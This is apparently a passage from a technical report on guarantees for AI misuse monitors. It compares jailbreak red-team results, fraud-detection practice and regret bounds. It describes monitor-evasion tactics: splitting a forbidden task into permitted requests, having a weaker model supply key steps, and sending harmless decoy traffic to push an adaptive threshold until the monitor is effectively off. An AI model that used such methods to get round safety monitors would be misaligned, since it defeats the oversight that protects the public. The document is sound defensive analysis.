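The defenders in this benchmark were models protecting themselves, not separate monitors, but the differences in their weaknesses are relevant to choosing a monitor. Attackers succeeded at similar rates overall against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7% of the time. An operator who could recognise that scenario would benefit greatly from switching to GPT-5.4, as would an attacker from choosing that scenario after noticing that Opus was running. Using three attacking models instead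 of one also uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of them.

### Safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers a similar two-stage monitor for cyberattacks. The monitor detects all or nearly all of the harmful requests in Anthropic's own collection, so testing on that collection can no longer distinguish it from a better monitor.

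Outside testers had more success, though not much. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. They never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. 10a Labs ran 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could weaponise, and an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to two of 200 questions.

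The four sessions show a gap that regret can't measure. Anthropic's policy permits each of the requests, so a monitor that passed them made no mistake according to the operator's labels. Every other candidate that passed them would also have had zero loss, and a candidate that blocked them would have had a loss for false alarms.

Anthropic also runs an automated attacker that gets 400 calls to the protected model and can go back and try again when blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, the previous version, and 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site. The tasks were mostly simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. A public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each specific to one task. On a revised version of the automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

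OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the model's own refusals. Separate classifiers also screen the traffic, so the remaining 8.5% is not the miss rate of OpenAI's monitor.

Some of Anthropic's improvement comes from blocking more harmless requests. The company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That upper limit can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges that Constitutional Classifiers++ refused, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic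 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards also block less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, though more than Claude Opus 5's do. Whether a conservatively tuned monitor is the best candidate depends on the loss the operator assigns to a false alarm.

### Why time to first break is not a miss rate

Red-teamers often report how long a system took to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes this time as a rough measure of the safeguards that the UK institute's red team has tested. The team broke one model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The time also varied by subject. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. By December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tried.

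Regret depends on something else, the share of attacks in actual traffic that a monitor misses. If a share wᵢ of attacks use tactic i, and the monitor misses a share qᵢ of those, then

miss rate = Σ wᵢ qᵢ, summed over all tactics.

Red-teamers search for a tactic with a high qᵢ. How long they take depends on how well hidden that tactic is, not on wᵢ, the share of real attackers who use it. Suppose a monitor has a single weakness that takes 1,000 hours to find. Its time to first break is 1,000 hours however many attackers use the weakness. But the monitor misses nothing while nobody knows of the weakness, and misses half of all attacks if someone posts it online and half of all attackers copy it.

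Dividing a red team's successes by its attempts doesn't give a miss rate either. The test of Constitutional Classifiers++ found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.0005%. But that vulnerability is a method that got at least six successful answers, and methods that got five or fewer don't count. The attempts include everything sent by participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so many may have been drafts or harmless trials. The ratio is also a poor measure of harm. Someone who sends 660,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak and then uses it 100 times has harmful successes on only 0.015% of their queries, but may still have everything they wanted.

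The miss rate in ordinary traffic could be lower or higher than in a red-team test. It could be lower because ordinary attackers risk a ban and have no grader to tell them when they have succeeded. The 76 templates behind most of the JailbreaksOverTime data also suggest that many of them copy old prompts, which monitors handle well. The rate could be higher because thousands of attackers can use a good method once it is public, while a red team reports it and stops.

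Misses also differ in how much harm they do. Disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Two of the jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tried lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. A jailbreak's value to an attacker can also change over time. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else knew of the vulnerability. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

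The tests on fixed collections are therefore the best available guide to q, but only for attacks like those collected. If the best sequence of monitors missed 1.4% of 10,000 such attacks, it would miss 140, and Fixed Share's standard bound would allow another 748. So the candidate monitors are good on familiar attacks, but the guarantee is weak because it allows so many additional misses. Even a perfect guarantee wouldn't help against a new attack that every candidate misses.

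### Can the operator add better candidates?

The regret bounds grow slowly with the number of candidates. In the example with 10,000 labelled attacks and ten changes, increasing the candidates from 20 to 1,000 raises Fixed Share's bound from 748 extra misses to 880. Candidates can also join partway through. The algorithm treats a new candidate as if its losses had matched the algorithm's own until it joined, so regret against that candidate counts only from then on.

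Some of the most useful additions are combinations of detectors already on the list. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, independently. An algorithm that competes with the better of the two can guarantee a miss rate of about 10%. A third candidate that flags an exchange whenever either monitor does would miss 1%. Twenty detectors can form about a million such combinations, and adding them all would raise Hedge's bound for 10,000 attacks only from 122 extra misses to 263. The operator would have to tighten the thresholds in each combination to limit false alarms, since otherwise the combination of all 20 would always have the fewest misses.

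The tests by Cunningham and colleagues support combining detectors of different kinds. Their probe paired with a small text classifier let fewer attacks through than a pair of text classifiers. They chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates every pair's results, but the pair with the probe did almost as well with equal weights.

Real misses are unlikely to stay independent, though, because an attacker facing a combination of monitors will look for attacks that all of them miss. Some gaps are common to every monitor from the start. An attacker who splits a forbidden task into permitted requests can get past any monitor that applies the policy to each exchange separately. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, and such a bug can disable every monitor that runs behind it.

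A new candidate monitor also has to exist before the attack does harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case that ended well. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms on routine coding. The technique was minor, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

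If the model had stayed online for those 18 days, attackers had used the technique 100 times a day, and no existing candidate could catch it, the monitor would have missed about 1,800 attacks and still had zero regret. With updates as fast as Sangfor's, which take 16 to 24 hours, it would have missed at most about 100, plus any that got through before anyone noticed. Faster updates therefore prevent most of the damage when a jailbreak does harm through repeated use, but none of it when the jailbreak's first user gets everything they need.

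## What does fraud detection show about opponents who adapt?

Banks and card companies have for decades faced opponents who adapt and are motivated by money, so their records are the closest test of the theory. Fraudsters change tactics when a defence improves, and detectors that keep learning from fresh labels catch more fraud than detectors that don't. But one team gained almost nothing by adjusting the weights of two detectors from day to day. Card companies also get many of their labels from victims, which AI companies mostly can't do.

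### How a card company gets its labels

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how a working system handles a payment:

1. The terminal checks things like the PIN, the balance and the spending limit.
2. Hand-written rules block payments that are clearly fraudulent, and the company authorises the rest.
3. More rules and a classifier score the authorised payments, partly by comparing each one with the cardholder's usual spending.
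4. Investigators take the few highest-scoring payments, phone the cardholders and record whether each payment was genuine. If one was fraudulent, they block the card.
5. Cardholders dispute other payments later, when they read their statements. After a set time, perhaps a month, the company counts every undisputed payment as genuine.

The company usually retrains the classifier once a day. A few labels arrive quickly, but the rest arrive late, and some of those are wrong because unnoticed fraud enters the training data as genuine payments.

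This system's classifier can't stop the first fraudulent payment on a card, only later ones. Online shops have to decide sooner. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft system that approves a purchase, rejects it or sends it to a reviewer, usually within a second. Reviewers answer in minutes or hours. Chargebacks, which follow when a cardholder disputes a payment, take weeks or months. The fraud rate for recent weeks looks lower than it is because many chargebacks haven't arrived yet.

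A shop eventually hears about most of the frauds it approved, but it learns that a rejection was wrong only if a reviewer or the customer says so. An AI company is in nearly the opposite position, because it mostly learns about what it flagged.

### Learning from two kinds of label

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied about 77 million online payments by European cardholders, from two periods between September 2013 and May 2015. About 0.2% were fraudulent. They proposed training one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the labels that arrived later, then averaging the two scores.

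The table shows how many fraudulent cards each method found per 100 cards checked, if investigators check 100 cards a day and the other labels arrive after 15 days.

| Training data | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 days only, never retrained | 20 | 23 |
| Late labels | 24 | 24 |
| Late labels and investigators' labels, pooled | 25 | 25 |
| Every label from the last 15 days (impossible in practice) | 27 | 31 |
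| Investigators' labels only | 35 | 36 |
| Two separate classifiers, averaged | 38 | 38 |

Most of the improvement over the frozen classifier came from the investigators' labels. Daily retraining on late labels alone added only one to four cards.

A classifier trained on every recent label did worse than one trained only on the investigators' labels. This may be partly because the investigators' labels covered a longer period, 30 days. They also come from suspicious payments, which are the ones a classifier has to tell apart when it picks the top 100. But when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how well the classifiers ranked all payments, the one trained only on investigators' labels came last. An AI company that wants to find attacks its monitor scores as harmless needs good ranking across all cases more than an accurate top 100.

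Trying to correct the bias in investigators' labels with importance weighting, which gives more weight to payments they were unlikely to check, made detection worse. In the 2014–15 data, with labels arriving after a week, the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 checks fell from 32 to 26. The weighting reduced the influence of the riskiest payments, which were the most useful. It also can't recover information about payments that investigators never check. The label-efficient version of Hedge relies on the same idea, but its guarantee requires every round to have some chance of getting a label.

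Another test created ten sudden changes by joining data from non-consecutive months. After the changes, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the combined system and by 12.5% for a classifier that used only late labels.

### Does it help to change the weights?

The combined system gives each classifier half the weight. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried giving more weight to whichever classifier had done better the day before, much as Hedge or Fixed Share would, but no version beat equal weights.

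They then checked how much any such method could gain. For each day they tried nine weights, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one that turned out best. A comparator that can change every day is the most generous in the theory of shifting regret, but this one did only minimally better than equal weights. The best weight was usually close to 0.5 and averaged about 0.52. In Balsubramani's terms, the tracking gain was close to zero even with no limit on switches.

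This doesn't mean that adapting is useless, because both classifiers learned from new data every day and had already absorbed many of the changes before anyone adjusted their weights. Sangfor's results were similar, with retraining gaining far more than perfect switching among frozen monitors would have. But the card test covers only two classifiers and measures only the riskiest payments.

Extreme weights had another drawback. A classifier with little weight has little influence on which cards the investigators check, so it gets few labels that could help it improve. This is the one-sided feedback problem again, and it would affect any algorithm that shifts weight towards whichever classifier is currently performing best.

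Mao and colleagues instead give the classifier recent fraud rates as inputs, such as the rate for a product over a short and a long window. When fraudsters start to target that product, its rate rises and the classifier's scores change without retraining. In several Microsoft businesses, this worked better than a static model trained on the same data. But this method also needs labels, so it can react only as fast as reviews and chargebacks come in.

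### Is it worth checking payments that look harmless?

Choosing which payments to check is a bandit problem, in which each check can exploit the classifier's current predictions or explore something new. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) tested several ways to divide 100 checks a day, using 12 million payments over 60 days from the payment company Worldline.

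The baseline was to check the 100 riskiest cases. Replacing five of them with random payments made the alerts significantly less precise. Replacing five with the payments the classifier was least certain about didn't help either. Only 0.35% of payments with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 62% of those above 0.99.

The method that helped most needed no extra checks. Each day, Carcillo and colleagues added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data and labelled them all genuine. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, about two of those labels are wrong. The extra data gave the classifier more ordinary payments to train on, and the precision of its alerts improved by 5.84% when measured by payment and by 3.21% when measured by card. An AI company could do the same with unflagged exchanges, though any missed attacks in the sample would train the monitor to keep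 missing them.

The study can't show whether exploration helps in the long run. Five random checks a day for 60 days cover 300 payments, which contain less than one fraud on average. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, an AI company that checked 300 exchanges at random would have about a 3% chance of finding any attacks. The study's measure of success also counts every exploratory check that finds no fraud as a failure, even though the benefit may come much later.

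Dal Pozzolo and colleagues add that investigators would ignore requests to check payments chosen only because their labels would be informative. Card companies can do without these checks because victims report much of the fraud that the classifier misses. An AI company doesn't get such reports, so it has more reason to pay for random audits.

### Did the criminals change, or the customers?

Ordinary spending also changes, and a drift detector may mostly detect those changes. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019) studied payments made in shops with Belgian cards over 92 days from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, the study trained a classifier to predict which day a payment came from. If the classifier was accurate, the payments on those two days differed.

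The days fell into four groups that closely matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. We can learn very little about criminals from these groups, because if fraud was as common as in the online data, the 20,000 training payments from each day contained only about 40 frauds.

Calendar changes are frequent but predictable, so learning them as a fixed rule gives a much smaller regret bound than treating each one as a surprise. The type of day changed 43 times in the 92 days. Suppose an operator has four detectors, treats each day as a round and takes the day's average loss. Fixed Share's bound for 43 changes is about 76, out of a maximum possible loss of 92. If the operator instead treats each way of assigning detectors to types of day as one candidate, there are only 256 candidates, and Hedge's bound against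 the best of them is 16.

Lucas and colleagues found little benefit from telling a fraud classifier the type of day. The area under the precision–recall curve, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average, but fell in two of the five test weeks. So the data can shift a lot without much change in how to detect fraud. An AI company could mistake the shift in usage from a new school term or a product launch for a change in attacks.

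Mao and colleagues report that fraudsters adapt faster than customers do. When a shop introduces a new defence, fraudsters look for another weakness in the shop or move elsewhere.

### Where fraud goes when a defence improves

Chip cards are the usual example. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, so chips made counterfeiting less profitable. They don't protect purchases made online or by phone, where a criminal needs only the card's details. In 2025, fraud on such purchases made up £423.5 million of the £594.9 million lost to fraud on British cards, or 71%, according to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026). Losses from this type of fraud were £11 million higher than in 2024, while losses from other card fraud fell by about £9 million. The growth of online shopping would also raise the share, so chips are probably only part of the explanation.

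Banks then added checks for risky online purchases, such as one-time passcodes. Which?, a British consumer organisation, reports that these deterred card fraudsters only briefly. Cases of remote card fraud reached a record 3.2 million in 2025, up 13% in a year. Criminals had also found ways to obtain the passcodes, according to a statement in Nasdaq Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion*.

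Whether the defences were winning depends on how you count. The table covers all unauthorised fraud, where criminals take money without the customer's consent. The figures for 2024 and early 2025 are calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Period | Losses | Cases | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £740 million | 3.43 million | £216 |
| 2025 | £703 million | 3.81 million | £185 |
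| First half of 2025 | £351 million | 1.98 million | £177 |
| First half of 2026 | £344 million | 1.64 million | £209 |

In 2025, losses fell while cases rose. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, counts each defrauded card or account as a case, rather than each person. The consumer group Which? suggests that fraudsters may have moved to smaller payments to avoid detection. If so, the change didn't last, because in the first half of 2026 cases fell sharply and the loss per case rose again. An algorithm would have recorded 2025 as a worse year than 2024 if it counted every miss as 1, but as a better year if it counted the money lost.

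Meanwhile, losses from scams in which criminals persuade victims to make the payment themselves rose by 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised losses fell by only £7 million, so most of this increase of about £57 million can't be money that criminals would otherwise have stolen from cards.

These scams are hard for a payment classifier to catch because the real customer, on the usual device, approves the payment. Attackers who split a forbidden task into permitted requests create a similar problem for an AI monitor. In both cases, better detection of the old attacks doesn't help much with the new ones.

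### A regret bound for money launderers

Money laundering is closer to AI misuse in one respect, because no victim receives a statement listing the laundered payments. Investigators take weeks or months to confirm a case, and less than 1% of laundered money is recovered, according to *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*.

The paper models banks that share a detection system, a regulator that freezes suspicious transactions, and launderers who see what the regulator froze and adapt. The regulator's policy adds up past risk scores, multiplying each by γ for every period that has passed. Launderers respond to a freeze only after δ periods. Under these assumptions, the paper derives a regret bound of order

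√(T |A| ln |A|) + δT(1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of strategies available to the launderers. The first term is the cost of learning which policy is best when launderers never adapt. The second is the extra loss when they do. It shrinks as γ approaches 1, because a policy that averages over a long history changes little in response to any one period.

The proof uses the delay between adaptations to apply ordinary regret theory, treating the launderers as oblivious during that time. But a delay doesn't limit what they remember, and ordinary regret loses much of its meaning against opponents who react.

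The second term is a bigger problem because it grows in proportion to T. With the paper's calibrated values, δ = 2.8 and γ = 0.87, it allows about 0.047 extra errors per period, or 47,000 over a million periods, before any constant factor. Keeping that term below √T would require a γ of at least 0.981, which means averaging over roughly the last 53 periods. The policy would then be slow to respond to new tactics, the same trade-off that batching creates.

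A longer delay should help the regulator, but it makes this bound worse. The proof allows up to T/δ adaptations, and each adds δ(1 − γ)² to the bound. The total is T(1 − γ)², without the δ in the published formula. The corrected term is smaller, but it no longer depends on how long the launderers take to respond.

The paper's simulations use more than 1.4 million synthetic transactions spanning ten days. The team trained detectors on the first eight days and let simulated launderers adapt during the last two. Accuracy, again measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, fell by 13.7% with a fixed threshold, 3.9% with γ = 0.5 and 1.2% with γ = 0.9. The launderers' behaviour depended on the team's own formula for the cost of adapting. Two test days also provide almost no evidence about regret over a long run.

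Another simulation concerns when to freeze a suspicious account. Freezing it stops a loss but ends the chance to learn from its later transactions. The paper treats this as a restless bandit, a problem in which the options keep changing even when nobody chooses them. Freezing every suspicious account immediately prevented 49.4% of the illicit value, while a policy that waited longer on well-connected accounts prevented 79.3%. Waiting can make sense when the loss is money. An AI company could perhaps watch a suspected spammer for another day, but it couldn't let someone keep getting help with a pathogen so that it could learn from the conversation.

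### Which conditions does AI misuse share with fraud?

Card fraud provides far more events to learn from, with about 131,000 fraudulent payments in the 2014–15 data alone. If there are 20 detectors and the best one changes ten times, Fixed Share's standard bound for that many labelled frauds is about 3,000 extra misses, or 2.3%, compared with 7.5% for 10,000 labelled attacks. AI companies handle enormous numbers of exchanges, but the share that are attacks is probably much smaller than the 0.2% of payments that are fraudulent in the card data.

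Late labels weaken the guarantee even for card fraud. Hedge's regret bound against the best single detector is 0.3% of those frauds if labels arrive at once, 19% if they are a week late and 39% if they are a month late. AI companies may wait longer, and most missed attacks never get a label. The person who got the forbidden answer won't report it. Someone harmed by the resulting scam or computer intrusion may go to the police, but usually can't know that an AI system helped, let alone which exchange was responsible.

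Alerts are also easier to check in card fraud than in safety monitoring. The investigator phones the cardholder, who knows whether the payment was genuine and has good reason to tell the truth. In safety monitoring, the user behind a flagged exchange is the suspect, and an attacker might give the same explanation as a biology student, so reviewers have to judge from the text alone. Fraud alerts are similarly hard to check when scam victims authorise the payment themselves, because a deceived customer may insist that it is genuine.

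Regret is a sum of losses, which suits fraud because losses of money can be added together. A bank can refund a stolen £200 and compare the year's losses with the cost of false alarms. Adding up losses is also reasonable for spam or small scams written with AI, where each miss does limited harm, but not for help with weapons, where a single miss could do far more.

Card fraudsters and people who attack AI systems both adapt to detection, but the card fraud studies don't show how well a new detector would work once fraudsters adapted to it. Dal Pozzolo, Carcillo and their colleagues tested their detectors on records of payments made while the card company's own system was running. The fraudsters had adapted to that system and couldn't respond to the detectors being tested. To measure their response, a company would have to run different detectors on separate groups of accounts for long enough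 that fraudsters adapted to each. An AI company could do the same for minor misuse, but attackers who share tactics across accounts would make the detectors harder to compare.

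## Which other guarantees could a monitor's operator give?

An operator could promise a steady false-alarm rate, human review of unfamiliar exchanges, a limit on how much attackers can probe the monitor, or a deadline for responding to new jailbreaks. None of these promises depends on how the monitor compares with the best sequence of candidates. The false-alarm promise is the easiest to prove, but it doesn't limit misses. The others limit harm from attacks, under assumptions that are harder to check.

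### A steady false-alarm rate

A monitor with a fixed threshold raises more false alarms when ordinary use changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a simple rule for correcting this. They designed it for forecasts that should contain the true answer a set share of the time, and tested it on stock-market volatility. Applied to a monitor, it works as follows:

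1. Choose a target rate α, such as 0.1% of harmless exchanges.
2. Keep a working level aₜ, which starts at the target. Flag an exchange if its score is among the highest share aₜ of recent harmless scores.
3. After each harmless exchange, set aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where errₜ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise.

A false alarm lowers the level and makes the monitor more lenient. Each harmless exchange that passes raises the level slightly. After T rounds, the average false-alarm rate differs from the target by at most

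(max(a, 1 − a) + γ) / (γT),

where a is the starting level. With γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, this is 0.2 percentage points after 100,000 rounds and 0.01 after two million.

The proof relies on the level staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below 0, the monitor flags nothing, so there are no false alarms and the level rises again. If it passes 1, the monitor flags everything and the level falls. The level's total change is γ times the gap between the target and actual numbers of false alarms, so that gap is also bounded. The argument doesn't depend on where the exchanges come from, so the bound also holds against reactive attackers. It remains meaningful against them because it involves no comparator that would have faced different attacks.

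Most operators worry only about having too many false alarms, and the same argument gives a much stronger bound on the excess. Over the whole run, the number of false alarms exceeds the target by at most (a + γ)/γ. With a starting level a of 0.1% and γ = 0.0001, that is 11 false alarms, so a million harmless exchanges produce at most 1,011, against a target of 1,000.

The step size has to suit the target, and a step of 0.005 is far too large for a target of 0.1%. One false alarm would lower the level by five times the target, which turns the monitor off, and undoing the change takes 999 harmless exchanges without a false alarm. Even if harmless scores don't drift, the monitor would be off about 45% of the time. With a step of 0.0001, the level stays close to the target, but the two-sided bound takes 100 million rounds to shrink to 0.01 percentage points.

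### Why this doesn't work for misses

Reviewers can find every false alarm by checking only the flagged exchanges. If the operator measures false alarms as a share of all traffic, it doesn't need labels for the exchanges that pass. At a rate of 0.1%, a million exchanges produce about 1,000 false alarms, which take about 17 hours to review at a minute each.

The same rule would fail if the operator used it to control misses, because the operator would mostly see attacks that the monitor had caught. Each caught attack would count as a success and make the monitor more lenient, until it caught nothing.

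A useless monitor can also have a steady false-alarm rate. For example, one that flags everything in every thousandth round and nothing in the other rounds has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. A monitor can also have a low false-alarm rate because it is broken. Leong found that reasoning models used as monitors can run out of tokens before they give a score, and that software may then record a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid scores in 100 attempts each. If the default score means "safe", these failures never cause false alarms.

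### A version for every stretch of rounds

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, rule out the alternating monitor by adding a regret guarantee. Their loss is (1 − α)x when the threshold is x below a harmless score, and αx when it is x above. The best fixed threshold under this loss is the one that a share α of the scores exceed, and alternating between extremes does much worse.

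Their algorithm adapts CBCE, the coin-betting method. On every stretch of k rounds, its regret is at most

15D √(k (ln T + 1)),

where D is the largest possible score. This is a poor bound for rare false alarms. With a target of 0.1%, a threshold so high that the monitor never flags anything loses at most 0.001D per round. The guarantee therefore can't exclude that monitor on stretches shorter than about five billion rounds.

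Low regret doesn't guarantee the right false-alarm rate either, so Bhatnagar and colleagues prove separate bounds on the rate. For the simplest version of their method, the bound on the error is of order α⁻² T^(−1/4) log T, where α is the target rate and T is the number of rounds. Even at a target of 10%, this bound falls below 100% only after about 100 trillion rounds, ignoring constant factors. To control the rate over every stretch of rounds, they need further assumptions about how the scores vary.

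The algorithm did better in tests than its bounds suggest. In one test on daily time series with a target error rate of 10%, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured the worst 20-step window of each series. The error rate in that window differed from the target by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for an earlier adaptive method and 47 for a method that didn't adapt. A monitor with a 0.1% target would need windows 100 times as long to expect as many errors in each.

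Leong tested another way to adapt, which doesn't need new labels. After a drift alarm, the method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. It failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers. A simple model could separate old traffic from new perfectly, so every old example got the same minimal weight. On one type of drift, compressing the data to 32 dimensions before weighting improved coverage (how often the system's set of possible labels included the right one) by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another.

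### Traffic designed to move the threshold

An attacker can weaken the false-alarm rule by sending harmless messages that look dangerous. Reviewers correctly mark the flags as false alarms, and each false alarm lowers the level. With a 0.1% target and γ = 0.0001, 11 false alarms in quick succession turn the monitor off if their scores are high enough. After that, one more per 1,000 exchanges keeps it nearly off, which takes about 1,000 harmless messages a day on a service with a million daily exchanges.

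The operator's promise still holds while this happens, because the attacker has used up the allowance for false alarms. The operator could set a minimum for the level, but then the false-alarm rate might exceed its target.

Attackers might also fool reviewers into recording real attacks as false alarms. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) proves that k such mistakes in T exchanges can increase the error in the rate by up to about 2k/T. In a million exchanges, 500 mistakes could add 0.1 percentage points, which equals the entire target. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

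Wang and colleagues propose, among other repairs, ignoring impossible reports, such as a false alarm when the threshold was too high to flag anything. This keeps the threshold from drifting far out of range, but it can't catch a plausible wrong label.

### Asking for help before an irreversible error

A monitor with a small average regret can still make a few catastrophic misses. Plaut and colleagues instead bound the total probability of a catastrophe for a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. For a monitor, the mentor would be a human reviewer, and the monitor would hold any exchange it asks about until the reviewer decides.

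In their model, the payoff of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding one throughout the run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's, and the aim is for this total to approach zero, which is much stronger than a shrinking average. The algorithm has two parts:

- It runs Hedge over possible decision rules, and occasionally asks the reviewer at random so that Hedge has labels to learn from.
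- When Hedge proposes a decision, the algorithm looks for a similar exchange in which the reviewer made that same decision. If there isn't one, it asks.

Hedge limits how often the algorithm errs, and the comparison with past exchanges limits how bad any one error can be. The theorem for two possible actions, such as flag and pass, gives regret of order

d L T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T,

where n is the number of features that describe an exchange. The number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), times a factor that grows with d log T and with how widely the exchanges vary. The theorem assumes that the reviewer follows a fixed rule from a known set with Littlestone dimension d. (A finite VC dimension is enough if attackers can't aim their inputs precisely.)

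It also assumes "local generalization", which means that if the learner copies the reviewer's decision from a similar exchange, the probability of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two exchanges.

Some limit on the reviewer's rule is necessary. Plaut and colleagues prove that without one, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question shrinks towards zero. In that worst case, catastrophe is almost certain even though the reviewer would have avoided it. The proof divides the possible inputs into more regions than the learner can ask about. The learner can't use an answer from one region to learn about the others, so it has to guess in most of them.

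### What would the reviews cost?

The powers of T in the theorem alone give about 100,000 reviews for a million exchanges if one feature describes each exchange, and 720,000 if ten do. The corresponding regret is 1% and 52%. These figures are optimistic because they omit a factor of log T, which is about 14 and would by itself raise the bound on reviews above a million in both cases.

| Features | Reviews per million exchanges | Reviewers needed for a million exchanges a day | Cost per exchange at $30 an hour |
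|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 208 | 5 cents |
| 10 | 720,000 | 1,500 | 36 cents |

The table assumes one minute per review and eight-hour days. The share of exchanges that need review falls slowly. With one feature, it drops from 10% over a million exchanges to about 3% over a billion.

Local generalization is a doubtful assumption for jailbreaks, because attackers look for harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. The theorem does allow attackers to react to the monitor's past decisions. It requires only some set of features in which dangerous and harmless exchanges lie far apart, and the algorithm doesn't require an interpretation of those features. But nobody has shown that such features exist for attacks that people haven't invented yet.

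The guarantee is also only as good as the reviewer, who might approve a forbidden task that arrives in harmless-looking pieces.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that needs fewer reviews. The algorithm requests a label in a random fraction T^(−1/3) of T rounds, which is 10,000 reviews for a million exchanges. In the other rounds, it outputs a set of possible labels and gets no feedback on whether the set contains the correct one. The guarantee is on coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label. With 20 possible thresholds, coverage over a million rounds will be within 4.5 percentage points of a level the operator chooses.

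This guarantee is far too loose for rare attacks. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that passes everything has an error rate of 0.01%. The guarantee's 4.5 percentage points would fall to 0.01 only after about 90 trillion exchanges. The guarantee also covers only oblivious attackers.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on prompts with 14 possible labels, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary prompts to 59% on prompts rewritten to evade it. The method queried the correct label for about 5% of prompts and kept its coverage above the guaranteed minimum. But in one setting on the rewritten prompts, its sets averaged three of the 14 labels and included the correct one only 72% of the time. When a set contains both "safe" and a type of risk, the operator has to decide whether to block.

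### A limit on probing

An operator can make attackers pay for each attempt by closing accounts that collect too many flags. Suppose an attack needs Q attempts, the monitor flags a share f of them, and the operator closes an account after k flags. The attack produces Qf flags in total, so it uses about

Qf/k accounts.

With Q = 500,000, f = 0.5 and k = 10, that is 25,000 accounts, each lasting about 20 attempts. The calculation doesn't depend on how attackers choose their prompts, so it covers reactive attackers as long as f stays the same.

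Whether 25,000 accounts are a serious obstacle depends on their price. They cost $2,500 at 10 cents each, $25,000 at $1, and $500,000 at $20. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend. A novice couldn't afford the attack if accounts cost more than $1.20. The price therefore matters more than the exact number of flags allowed, and identity checks may be the best way to raise it.

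Closing accounts could have made UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers much more expensive. The attack used accounts exempt from bans, and its 660,000 queries cost about $330. If half the queries had been flagged and each account had been closed after ten flags, the attack would have needed 33,000 accounts. Even at 10 cents each, those accounts would have cost ten times as much as the queries.

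Attackers can use fewer accounts by sending prompts that the monitor is less likely to flag. But they then learn less from each verdict, because a verdict is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely. If f fell to 5%, an attack that needed the same total information would take about 1.7 million attempts instead of 500,000, but only 8,700 accounts.

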